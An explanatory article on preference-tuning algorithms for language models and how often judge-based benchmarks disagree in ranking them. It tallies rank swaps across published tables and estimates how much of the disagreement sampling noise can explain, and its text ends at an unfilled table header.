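# When alignment benchmarks disagree about which training method is better

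## Preference-tuning methods and the benchmarks that rank them

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. Each prompt in the training data comes with two responses and a label for which one a person or another model preferred. Researchers have published dozens of algorithms for this stage. To show that a new one beats the old ones, they usually run a benchmark in which a separate language model judges the answers. These benchmarks sometimes disagree about which method is better, even when they test the same two trained models.

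### From SFT model to preference-tuned model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers to prompts. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for everything below. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), whose set-up later papers have copied, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, to make its SFT model. It then preference-tuned that model on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with a better and a worse response to each. In a second set-up, an instruction-tuned model wrote five responses to every prompt, and a small scoring model, not a human, rated them. The highest- and lowest-rated responses became the pair.

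*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older, two-step way to use such pairs and then replaces it. The first step trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a number called a reward, to give winning responses higher rewards than losing ones. This step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second step uses reinforcement learning to increase the language model's reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

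Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The penalized problem has a known best solution: take the SFT model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. For one pair, the loss that remains is

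$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \quad \text{where } d_w = \log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi_0(y_w) \text{ and } d_l = \log \pi(y_l) - \log \pi_0(y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response to the prompt, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure how much training has raised the probability of the winner and the loser. The logistic function turns the scaled difference between them into a predicted chance that the winner wins, and the negative log makes the loss small when that chance is close to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so $d_w$ and $d_l$ are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Because the loss depends only on the gap between $d_w$ and $d_l$, it can fall while both responses become less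 probable, as long as $d_l$ falls further than $d_w$. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Most alternatives to DPO change part of this formula. In the table, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are as above, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities of the winner and loser under the model being trained, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their lengths in tokens. The losses follow Meng and colleagues, except that KTO's second term has the opposite sign inside $\sigma$, so that the loss falls as the losing response becomes less probable. The remaining Greek letters are constants that the experimenter chooses.

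| Method | Loss on one pair | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | $\left(d_w - d_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | It aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser, where DPO keeps widening the gap. |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta d_w - z) + \lambda_l\,\sigma(\beta d_l - z)$ | It compares each good or bad response with a reference point $z$, so the data need not come in pairs. |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta \ell_w - \beta \ell_l) - \lambda \ell_w$ | It drops the reference model and adds an SFT term that keeps the winner probable. |
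| ORPO | $-\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$ | It also drops the reference model and adds an SFT term, but compares odds, with $p = \exp(\ell/n)$. |
| R-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta d_w - \beta d_l + \alpha n_w - \alpha n_l)$ | It adds a length term, so that a pair with a longer winner has less pull on the model. |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - \ell_w + \ell_l) - \lambda \ell_w$ | It drops the reference model, stops widening the gap once it reaches $\delta$, and adds an SFT term. |
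| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\ell_w - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\ell_l - \gamma\right)$ | It drops the reference model, averages log-probability per token, and demands a margin $\gamma$. |

All of these methods are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are online. During training the model writes new responses, a reward model or an answer key scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. PPO needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) summarizes GRPO as removing that network and normalizing each reward within a group of responses. An online method therefore gets feedback on what the model currently writes, while an offline method trains on text that may come from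 a different or earlier model.

### How a judge-based benchmark produces its number

AlpacaEval 2, the simplest case, uses a fixed set of 805 instructions chosen to represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives each instruction with the two responses in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, so a model at 22% is well behind GPT-4 Turbo by this judge's ratings. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

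Arena-Hard v0.1 uses harder prompts and a more detailed verdict. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500, most of them technical. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge, comparing each model's responses with those of a baseline, an early GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314). For each prompt, it first writes its own answer and then picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the responses reversed, which gives 1,000 verdicts per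 model. A Bradley-Terry fit converts these into a win rate against the baseline.

MT-Bench has no baseline. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. A judge model usually grades each response on its own from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading single answers may miss subtle differences, and that absolute grades are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. With only 80 questions, the scores are also close together. In one of the four settings Meng and colleagues tested, all nine methods scored between 6.2 and 6.6.

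According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, on March 26, 2026, along with the baseline model gpt-4-0314. Losing a baseline does little harm because its stored responses remain usable, but a judge has to be run again for every new model. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes another DPO variant, leaves Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation for this reason.

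Arena-Hard v2.0 replaced the prompts as well as the models. It has 500 hard prompts in software engineering and mathematics and another 250 in creative writing. The leaderboards in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) put o3-mini at exactly 50 on the first set and Gemini 2.0 Flash at exactly 50 on the second, with no margin of error, as expected for baselines. The judge is less firmly specified than before. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, notes that the documentation gives Gemini 2.5 with a style adjustment as the official configuration, while the code defaults to GPT-4.1.

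Other papers from 2026 use different judges. *SPARD* (2026) has GPT-4o judge the creative-writing prompts, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) runs Arena-Hard v0.1 with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. So two papers that both report "Arena-Hard" may differ in prompts, baseline and judge. OpenAI plans to retire both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, but nobody can withdraw Llama-3.3-70B, because its weights are open.

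### Scoring by reward model

A reward model can replace the judge. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so researchers can use it to score each trained model's responses to the same prompts. They can then average each method's scores, or calculate a win rate by counting how often its response scores higher than the baseline's response to the same prompt.

The reward model scores each response separately, so presentation order cannot affect the result. But the scores have no natural zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every implied preference unchanged, so an average reward is meaningful only when compared with another average over the same prompts. Win rate and average reward can also disagree. If a method beats its rival by one point on two prompts and loses by five on a third, it wins most of the comparisons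 but has the lower average.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench look similar but rank reward models. They present pairs of responses in which the better one is already known and count how often a reward model scores it higher, so they don't measure the language models later tuned with those reward models. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests both judges and reward models in the same way. GPT-4o scored about 57% on it using Arena-Hard's judging instructions, which measures its ability to judge answers rather than write them.

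### Counting disagreements

A swap is a pair of methods that two benchmarks put in opposite order. The swap rate is the number of swaps divided by the number of pairs. Four methods make six pairs. Suppose benchmark X ranks them A, B, C, D, and two other benchmarks rank them as follows:

| Benchmark | Order, best first | Swaps against X | Swap rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | B, A, D, C | A–B, C–D | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
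| Z | A, D, C, B | B–C, B–D, C–D | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and without ties it equals 1 minus twice the swap rate. Two rankings drawn at random have a tau of 0 on average. Neither tau nor the swap rate reflects where in the ranking the swaps fall. Y agrees with X better than Z does, but Y puts a different method first, and the top method matters most to someone choosing one. Ties need a separate rule, and they are common on MT-Bench because papers round its scores to one decimal.

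Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 well-known models with the votes on Chatbot Arena and found a tau of 0.80. If no models tied, that is a swap rate of 10%, or 19 of the 190 pairs. For MT-Bench, tau was 0.64, a swap rate of about 18%. But those 20 models ranged from Llama-2-70B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that far apart are easy to order. Methods that all start from one SFT model and train on the same preference pairs should be much closer together, so the swap rates for them are probably higher.

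### Five explanations for a swap

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO and CPO ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks in their experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct. SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.8% for CPO. On Arena-Hard v0.1, CPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 21.0%.

Sampling noise could explain the disagreement. A gap of 1.6 points on 500 prompts amounts to eight prompts, and a different sample of 500 might well have put SimPO first. If noise is the only cause, rank swaps should occur mostly between methods with nearly equal scores and become rarer as the number of prompts grows.

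Scores also vary by chance with the training seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. A method's published score often comes from a single run. On a math test, Li found a standard deviation of 2.0 points between two DPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. That much variation would be enough to reorder close methods when two papers train their own models. It is a weaker explanation for disagreement when both benchmarks test the same checkpoint (the same saved weights), because a lucky run should do well on both to the extent that they measure the same thing.

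Both benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge here, but gave it different instructions, which also affect scores. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return a verdict without reasoning first, and removed some other instructions too, the tested model's score fell by 4.1 points, mostly because the judge called more ties. Such a shift reverses the methods' ranking only if it changes one method's score more than the other's. Rerunning the same judge with the same instructions on the same responses changed the outcome on 21% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point, but three such runs placed the model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

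Length bias is also a judge bias, but it is common and measurable enough to treat separately. Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in other words, and two of their three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspected that Arena-Hard favored them for this because it had no length penalty. That may be right, but length correction can't fully explain why Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 disagreed, because SimPO also led on AlpacaEval 2's uncorrected win rate, by 34.8% to 28.8%.

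Finally, the methods may really have different strengths. AlpacaEval 2 consists of everyday instructions and Arena-Hard mostly of technical problems, and CPO could be better on technical problems but worse on everyday instructions. Both rankings would then be right, and the choice of method would depend on which prompts the model will receive.

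## How often methods swap places in published results

The table in which SimPO and CPO swapped places between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard covers four starting models. Meng and colleagues tuned each with nine methods: DPO, its seven variants described above, and RRHF, a ranking loss on the average log-probability per token with an added SFT term. That gives 36 pairs of methods per model, or 144 in total. The paper does not count swaps, but its printed scores show that 38 of the 144 pairs (26%) change order between the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard v0.1. That is well above the rate of about 10% between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena for 20 well-known models.

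| Starting model | Swaps in 36 pairs | Kendall's tau | First on AlpacaEval 2 | First on Arena-Hard | Best of the other eight on AlpacaEval 2 | Best of the other eight on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | 0.78 | SimPO | SimPO | R-DPO | R-DPO |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 5 | 0.72 | SimPO | SimPO | DPO | IPO |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 9 | 0.50 | SimPO | SimPO | R-DPO | DPO |
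| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20, plus one tie | −0.14 | SimPO | CPO | R-DPO | CPO |

("The other eight" leaves out SimPO, the paper's own method. For tau, the tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.)

More than half of the swaps come from a single starting model. Without Mistral-7B-Instruct the count is 18 in 108, or 17%. With it, the two benchmarks disagree slightly more often than two random rankings would. The full scores for that model are:

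| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (rank) | Arena-Hard (rank) | Swaps with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 (1) | 21.0 (2) | 1 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 (2) | 16.1 (9) | 7 |
| DPO | 26.8 (3) | 16.3 (7) | 6 |
| RRHF | 25.3 (4) | 18.1 (5) | 5 |
| KTO | 24.5 (5=) | 17.9 (6) | 4 |
| ORPO | 24.5 (5=) | 20.8 (3) | 4 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1 (7) | 18.9 (4) | 5 |
| CPO | 23.8 (8) | 22.6 (1) | 7 |
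| IPO | 20.3 (9) | 16.2 (8) | 1 |

(Each swap appears twice in the last column, once for each method, so the column adds up to 40.)

R-DPO drops from second place to last, and CPO rises from eighth to first. These two methods account for 13 of the 20 swaps. They are also at opposite extremes in response length. Using AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate instead of the length-controlled one reduces the number of swaps from 20 to 7.

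The total of 38 swaps depends on which of the paper's tables you count from. An appendix repeats the scores with confidence intervals, and a few differ from the main table. For the Llama-3-8B base model, the two tables assign the AlpacaEval 2 scores of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO differently. The main table gives CPO 10.8%, while the appendix gives RRHF 10.8% and CPO 12.3%. The appendix looks more plausible because it lists the 12.3% score with the longest responses of the nine methods, and CPO also produced the longest responses on AlpacaEval 2 in two of the other three settings. Counting from the appendix gives 3 swaps for that model, 8 for Mistral-7B and 35 in total. A transcription error like this changes several ranks at once but barely changes the overall rate of swaps.

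### The top place and the middle

Only one of the 38 swaps involves SimPO, and it is with CPO. SimPO appears in 32 of the 144 pairs, so its swap rate is 3%. Among pairs of the other eight methods, the rate is 37 in 112, or 33%.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give nearly the same answer about whether SimPO does well, but they are less consistent about how the eight established methods compare. The best of those eight is the same on both benchmarks for only one of the four starting models, and the worst also matches for only one. On the Llama-3-8B base model, for example, IPO is 3.8 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but 1.9 points ahead on Arena-Hard.

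Changing the training data can also change how methods rank. Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiments using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the better and worse responses. Most methods scored higher, and the number of swaps rose from 4 to 9, with one tie. IPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, 36.6% to 36.5%, but trailed it by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. Smaller differences are easier to reverse, and Meng and colleagues comment that better data and a strong starting model shrink the differences between algorithms.

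### MT-Bench: many ties and two sets of winners

MT-Bench separates the same models poorly. Meng and colleagues graded every response set twice, once with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and once with the older GPT-4. Under GPT-4 Turbo, SimPO is first or tied for first with all four starting models. Under GPT-4 it is first with none of them:

| Starting model | Best on MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Best on MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
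|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | SimPO | SLiC-HF and R-DPO |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | SLiC-HF and IPO |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | SimPO and R-DPO | KTO |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO, DPO, IPO, CPO and R-DPO | IPO |

Most MT-Bench margins are a tenth or two of a point. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 gave the model before preference tuning 8.1, more than it gave six of the nine tuned versions. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both put all six above the starting model, so their lower MT-Bench scores don't show that tuning made them worse. Meng and colleagues suspect that small MT-Bench differences are due to chance.

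Ties also make MT-Bench seem to agree with the length-controlled win rate more than it does. Across the four settings, 25 pairs of methods swap places between the length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, compared with 38 when Arena-Hard replaces MT-Bench. But another 24 pairs have identical MT-Bench scores after rounding, so they can't swap.

### Tables from later papers

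Most papers that propose a new method now copy this design, so we can repeat the count. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-SimPO, which replaces SimPO's fixed margin $\gamma$ with a separate margin for each training pair. The margin is larger where the model already separates the two responses clearly and smaller where the pair is ambiguous. The paper compares γ-SimPO with nine other methods on four instruction-tuned models. Two of the nine are new here: β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training, and rDPO, which allows for a fixed share of wrong labels and is unrelated to R-DPO despite the name.

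Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed UAPO in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*. UAPO learns an anchor score for each prompt and trains the model so that the winning response scores above the anchor and the losing response scores below it. SimUAPO applies the same idea to SimPO. The count includes only their results for Gemma-2-9B. Most of the baseline scores for their other two models match those of Meng and colleagues to the last decimal, so including them would count the same experiments twice.

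*LSC-DPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for eleven tuned methods, starting from Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Its own method raises or lowers $\beta$ during training to keep the loss responsive to further changes.

| Source | Compared with length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Starting models | Swaps / pairs | Ties | Swap rate | Swaps / pairs involving the paper's own methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
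| Meng and colleagues | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 4 | 38 / 144 | 1 | 26% | 1 / 32 |
| Sun and colleagues | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 4 | 28 / 180 | 4 | 16% | 1 / 36 |
| Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 1 | 6 / 36 | 0 | 17% | 1 / 15 |
| Meng and colleagues | MT-Bench | 4 | 25 / 144 | 24 | 17% | 0 / 32 |
| *LSC-DPO* | MT-Bench | 2 | 7 / 110 | 17 | 6% | 0 / 20 |

About one pair of methods in six typically seems to swap places between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and Mistral-7B-Instruct in the SimPO paper looks like an exception. Sun and colleagues also started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, with preference labels from ArmoRM, and their results have 7 swaps in 45 pairs. Among the seven methods that appear in both papers, the SimPO results have 11 swaps in 21 pairs, while those from Sun and colleagues have 3. So the high swap rate in the SimPO paper is not a fixed property of these methods on this starting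 model.

Sun and colleagues' MT-Bench scores are even closer together than those in the SimPO paper. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ten training methods score between 8.8 and 9.1. γ-SimPO has the best average over the four models, 9.18, followed by γ-DPO, which applies the same modification to DPO, at 9.10. But ORPO ties with γ-SimPO for first on Mistral, and β-DPO and γ-DPO both beat γ-SimPO on Gemma.

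The grading may also have changed between rows. The untuned Llama and Mistral models score 8.1 and 7.5, exactly as they did under GPT-4 in the SimPO paper, but DPO on Llama scores 9.1, while the comparable earlier run scored 8.2.

### The same benchmark in two papers

Some of these papers ran nearly the same experiment, so their rankings should agree if benchmark rankings reflect stable differences between the methods. Meng et al. and Sun et al. both tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses rated by ArmoRM and used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven methods in both papers, 2 swap places on AlpacaEval 2 and 9 swap places on Arena-Hard.

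On Arena-Hard, the top four methods in the first paper are IPO, SimPO, DPO and R-DPO, in that order. The second paper has the same top four in reverse order. The bottom three, CPO, ORPO and KTO, are also reversed. In each paper, only 1.5 points separate first place from fourth.

*LSC-DPO* followed the SimPO recipe for the Llama-3-8B base model. Among the eight methods it shares with the SimPO paper, 6 of the 28 pairs swap order between the two papers on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, or 5 with the appendix scores. This rate is at least as high as the one between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard within the SimPO paper for the same starting model. Some scores changed a lot. IPO fell from 14.4% to 8.6%, and ORPO fell from 12.2% to 6.4%, slightly below the SFT model.

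Part of the difference between papers must come from the evaluation itself, because even models that weren't retrained get different scores. The untuned Mistral-7B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 17.1% in Meng and colleagues, 19.0% in Wang and colleagues and 21.3% in Sun and colleagues. When Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated the SimPO team's released checkpoints in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, the DPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 9.4%, compared with 18.2% originally. Sun and colleagues warn that results depend on the AlpacaEval software version, and Wang and colleagues attribute differences from the SimPO paper to the GPT version, but neither paper isolates the cause.

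If every method's score shifts equally, the ranking stays the same, but mixing old and new scores in one table can change it. Wang and colleagues report two sets of SimPO scores, one copied and one from their own runs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimUAPO scores 51.2% on AlpacaEval 2, which is above the new SimPO score of 50.1% but below the copied score of 53.7%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimUAPO scores below both.

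### Why new methods rarely swap

In the three comparisons with Arena-Hard, methods swap places in 3 of the 83 pairs that include a paper's own method (4%) and in 69 of the 277 other pairs (25%). Some of this gap is expected, since a method with a large lead is hard to overtake on any benchmark. But selection may partly explain the lead. Authors keep working on their method until it does well on the benchmarks they plan to report, and a method that wins on one and loses on the other makes a weaker paper.

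SimPO provides a rough test because it appears both as a new method and as a baseline. In the paper that introduced it, it swaps places with the other method in 1 of 32 pairs. As a baseline, it swaps in 10 of 36 pairs in Sun and colleagues and in 3 of 8 pairs for Gemma-2-9B in Wang and colleagues. On Sun and colleagues' Gemma-2-9B models, it ranks second of ten on AlpacaEval 2 and seventh on Arena-Hard.

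The starting models differ between these papers, so the comparison isn't clean, but the contest between SimPO and DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels comes closer:

| Source | SimPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO and DPO on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 53.7 and 48.2 | 36.5 and 35.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 54.3 and 46.8 | 31.5 and 32.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, own runs | 50.1 and 41.2 | 27.7 and 33.9 |

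All three papers agree on which method is better on AlpacaEval 2, but only the paper that introduced SimPO puts it ahead on Arena-Hard. Three papers are too few to prove a bias in favor of new methods, and the other two could also be biased, because they present improved versions of SimPO that look better when SimPO itself scores poorly.

Unequal tuning can create such a bias unintentionally. Meng and colleagues were more careful than most, searching four learning rates for every method and warning that earlier work had probably under-tuned its baselines. But they still tried twelve combinations of the two constants specific to SimPO and only three values of the one specific to DPO. More searching does not guarantee a high rank, though, since they tried sixteen combinations for SLiC-HF and it never ranked above sixth on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

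In an experiment in *LSC-DPO*, raising DPO's initial $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 cut its length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 10.4%, which would move it from fifth to eighth among the paper's eleven methods. The paper also used the same learning rate for every method, although Meng and colleagues had found that the best rate varies by method. Using a single rate may explain some of the paper's low baseline scores.

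The choice of tuning data also matters. The LSC-DPO team narrowed down their method's settings on separate development data before the main AlpacaEval 2 evaluation. Sun and colleagues plotted AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores for Gemma against $\tau$, the constant that limits how far the margins can vary in their method, γ-SimPO. The scores peaked at 20, the value they used for Gemma in the main results. If they chose it from that plot, γ-SimPO had a small advantage on the same prompts later used to rank it.

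None of the tables counted here shows how much a method's score varies over repeated training runs. The intervals in the SimPO and γ-PO papers cover only the uncertainty in one trained model's score. When two methods swap places, the swap may therefore be specific to the two checkpoints tested.

### Benchmarks that papers leave out

A published table can only show swaps between the benchmarks its authors chose to report. *LSC-DPO* openly leaves Arena-Hard out of its main comparison, which is fair because the original judge is no longer available. In an appendix, the team scored the old SimPO checkpoints with GPT-4.1 instead, and every tuned model fell below the SFT model. The appendix table has no row for LSC-DPO itself, so the paper doesn't show whether the method that leads on AlpacaEval 2 would also lead on Arena-Hard with this judge. The paper's 6% swap rate comes only from the coarser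 MT-Bench.

Average scores also depend on how benchmarks are weighted. Sun and colleagues rank methods by the average of their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, their raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and their Arena-Hard score, so AlpacaEval 2 counts twice. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO comes second by this average, although five methods beat it on Arena-Hard. If the average included only the length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard, SimPO would still be second, at 42.9 against 42.3 for β-DPO, but its lead would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.6.

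We can't count swaps on benchmarks that authors left out without saying so, which probably makes new methods look more stable than they are. These omissions should distort the order of the baselines much less, because the inventors of γ-SimPO have little to gain from KTO beating ORPO. The 25% rate among pairs of baselines is therefore a better guide to how often the two benchmarks disagree about methods, although it includes any disagreement caused by careless tuning and single runs.

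## How many swaps sampling noise alone would produce

Sampling noise is the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited set of prompts. We can use standard statistics to calculate its size and estimate how many of the swaps in the SimPO paper it could explain on its own.

### The standard error of a win rate

Treat the prompts as a random draw from a much larger pool. On each prompt the model either wins, for a score of 1, or loses, for a score of 0. Let $p$ be its true win rate over the whole pool. A win is $1-p$ above the average and happens with probability $p$, while a loss is $p$ below it and happens with probability $1-p$. The average squared deviation, or variance, is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is its square root:

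$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of prompt samples would give a win rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Prompts | True win rate 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard v0.1) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 80 (as many as MT-Bench has) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

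Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the per-prompt scores by $\sqrt{n}$ and also works for grades and fractional scores. This formula is needed for AlpacaEval 2 because the judge returns probabilities, which vary less than pure wins and losses. For SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report an error of 1.4 points on the raw win rate, while the win-or-loss formula gives 1.7. They label these errors "standard deviation" and report none for length-controlled win rates.

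MT-Bench scores are grades, so the last row of the table doesn't apply to them directly. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much MT-Bench grades vary between questions, between responses and for other reasons. For a 7-billion-parameter model, its figures imply a standard error of about 0.2 points when one judge grades one response per question. Many of the MT-Bench gaps between methods are no larger than that.

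### Two methods on the same prompts

If two methods answered separate sets of prompts, the variances of their scores would add up, and two errors of 1.7 points would give an error of 2.4 points for the difference. But benchmarks give every method the same prompts. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so some of the bad luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. The paired formula accounts for this:

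$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on individual prompts. When both methods have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times as large at $r = 0$, the same size at $r = 0.5$, and 0.63 times as large at $r = 0.8$. Anyone who has the per-prompt scores, and not just a published table of averages, can avoid calculating $r$ by subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and applying the ordinary standard error formula to the differences.

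*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with correct answers. The error of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to the error of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. Nobody has shown that this holds for judge-based win rates. The correlation could well be higher for preference-tuned methods, since they share a starting model and are compared with the same baseline response on each prompt. The calculations below use 0.5, with 0 as the cautious extreme.

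Readers often check instead whether two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. If both scores have a standard error of 1.7 points, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 6.7 points. An unpaired test at the 5% level needs a gap of 4.7 points, and a paired test needs 3.3 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5. In one set of simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from populations with the same mean overlapped 99.5% of the time, whereas a 5% test would find no significant difference 95% of the time. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching the 5% test. That figure is for separate samples, and for paired scores with a correlation of 0.5 the matching interval would be about 67%.

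### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. It draws 805 prompts from the original 805 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average but useful for more complicated estimates. The length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard's Bradley-Terry fit are both more complicated than a simple average. A comparison of two methods has to use the same prompts for both in each resample.

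Arena-Hard collects two verdicts per prompt, and resampling them as if they were independent could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to 1.41. Meng and colleagues give CPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct an Arena-Hard interval of 20.8% to 25.0%, while the formula for 500 prompts gives 18.9% to 26.3%. Most of their other Arena-Hard intervals are also about half as wide as the formula gives. Counting ties as half a win would explain some of the difference, and resampling single verdicts could explain more.

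A bootstrap over prompts also misses any error the judge repeats on every prompt. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) cites a Gemini-2.5 model whose Arena-Hard score falls from 79.0% ± 2 to 49.1% ± 2.5 when the judge changes.

### The chance that two benchmarks disagree

Suppose method A is truly better than method B by $d$ points on both benchmarks. Benchmark 1 measures the gap with standard error $s_1$, so it puts A first with probability $p_1 = \Phi(d/s_1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For benchmark 2 the probability is $p_2 = \Phi(d/s_2)$. The benchmarks disagree if exactly one of them puts A first:

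$$P(\text{disagree}) = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

The unpaired error is typically 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at a win rate of about 35%, and 2.9 points on Arena-Hard at about 30%. A correlation of 0.5 reduces these errors to 1.7 and 2.05 points.

| True gap on both benchmarks | Chance of disagreement, unpaired errors | Chance of disagreement, paired errors |
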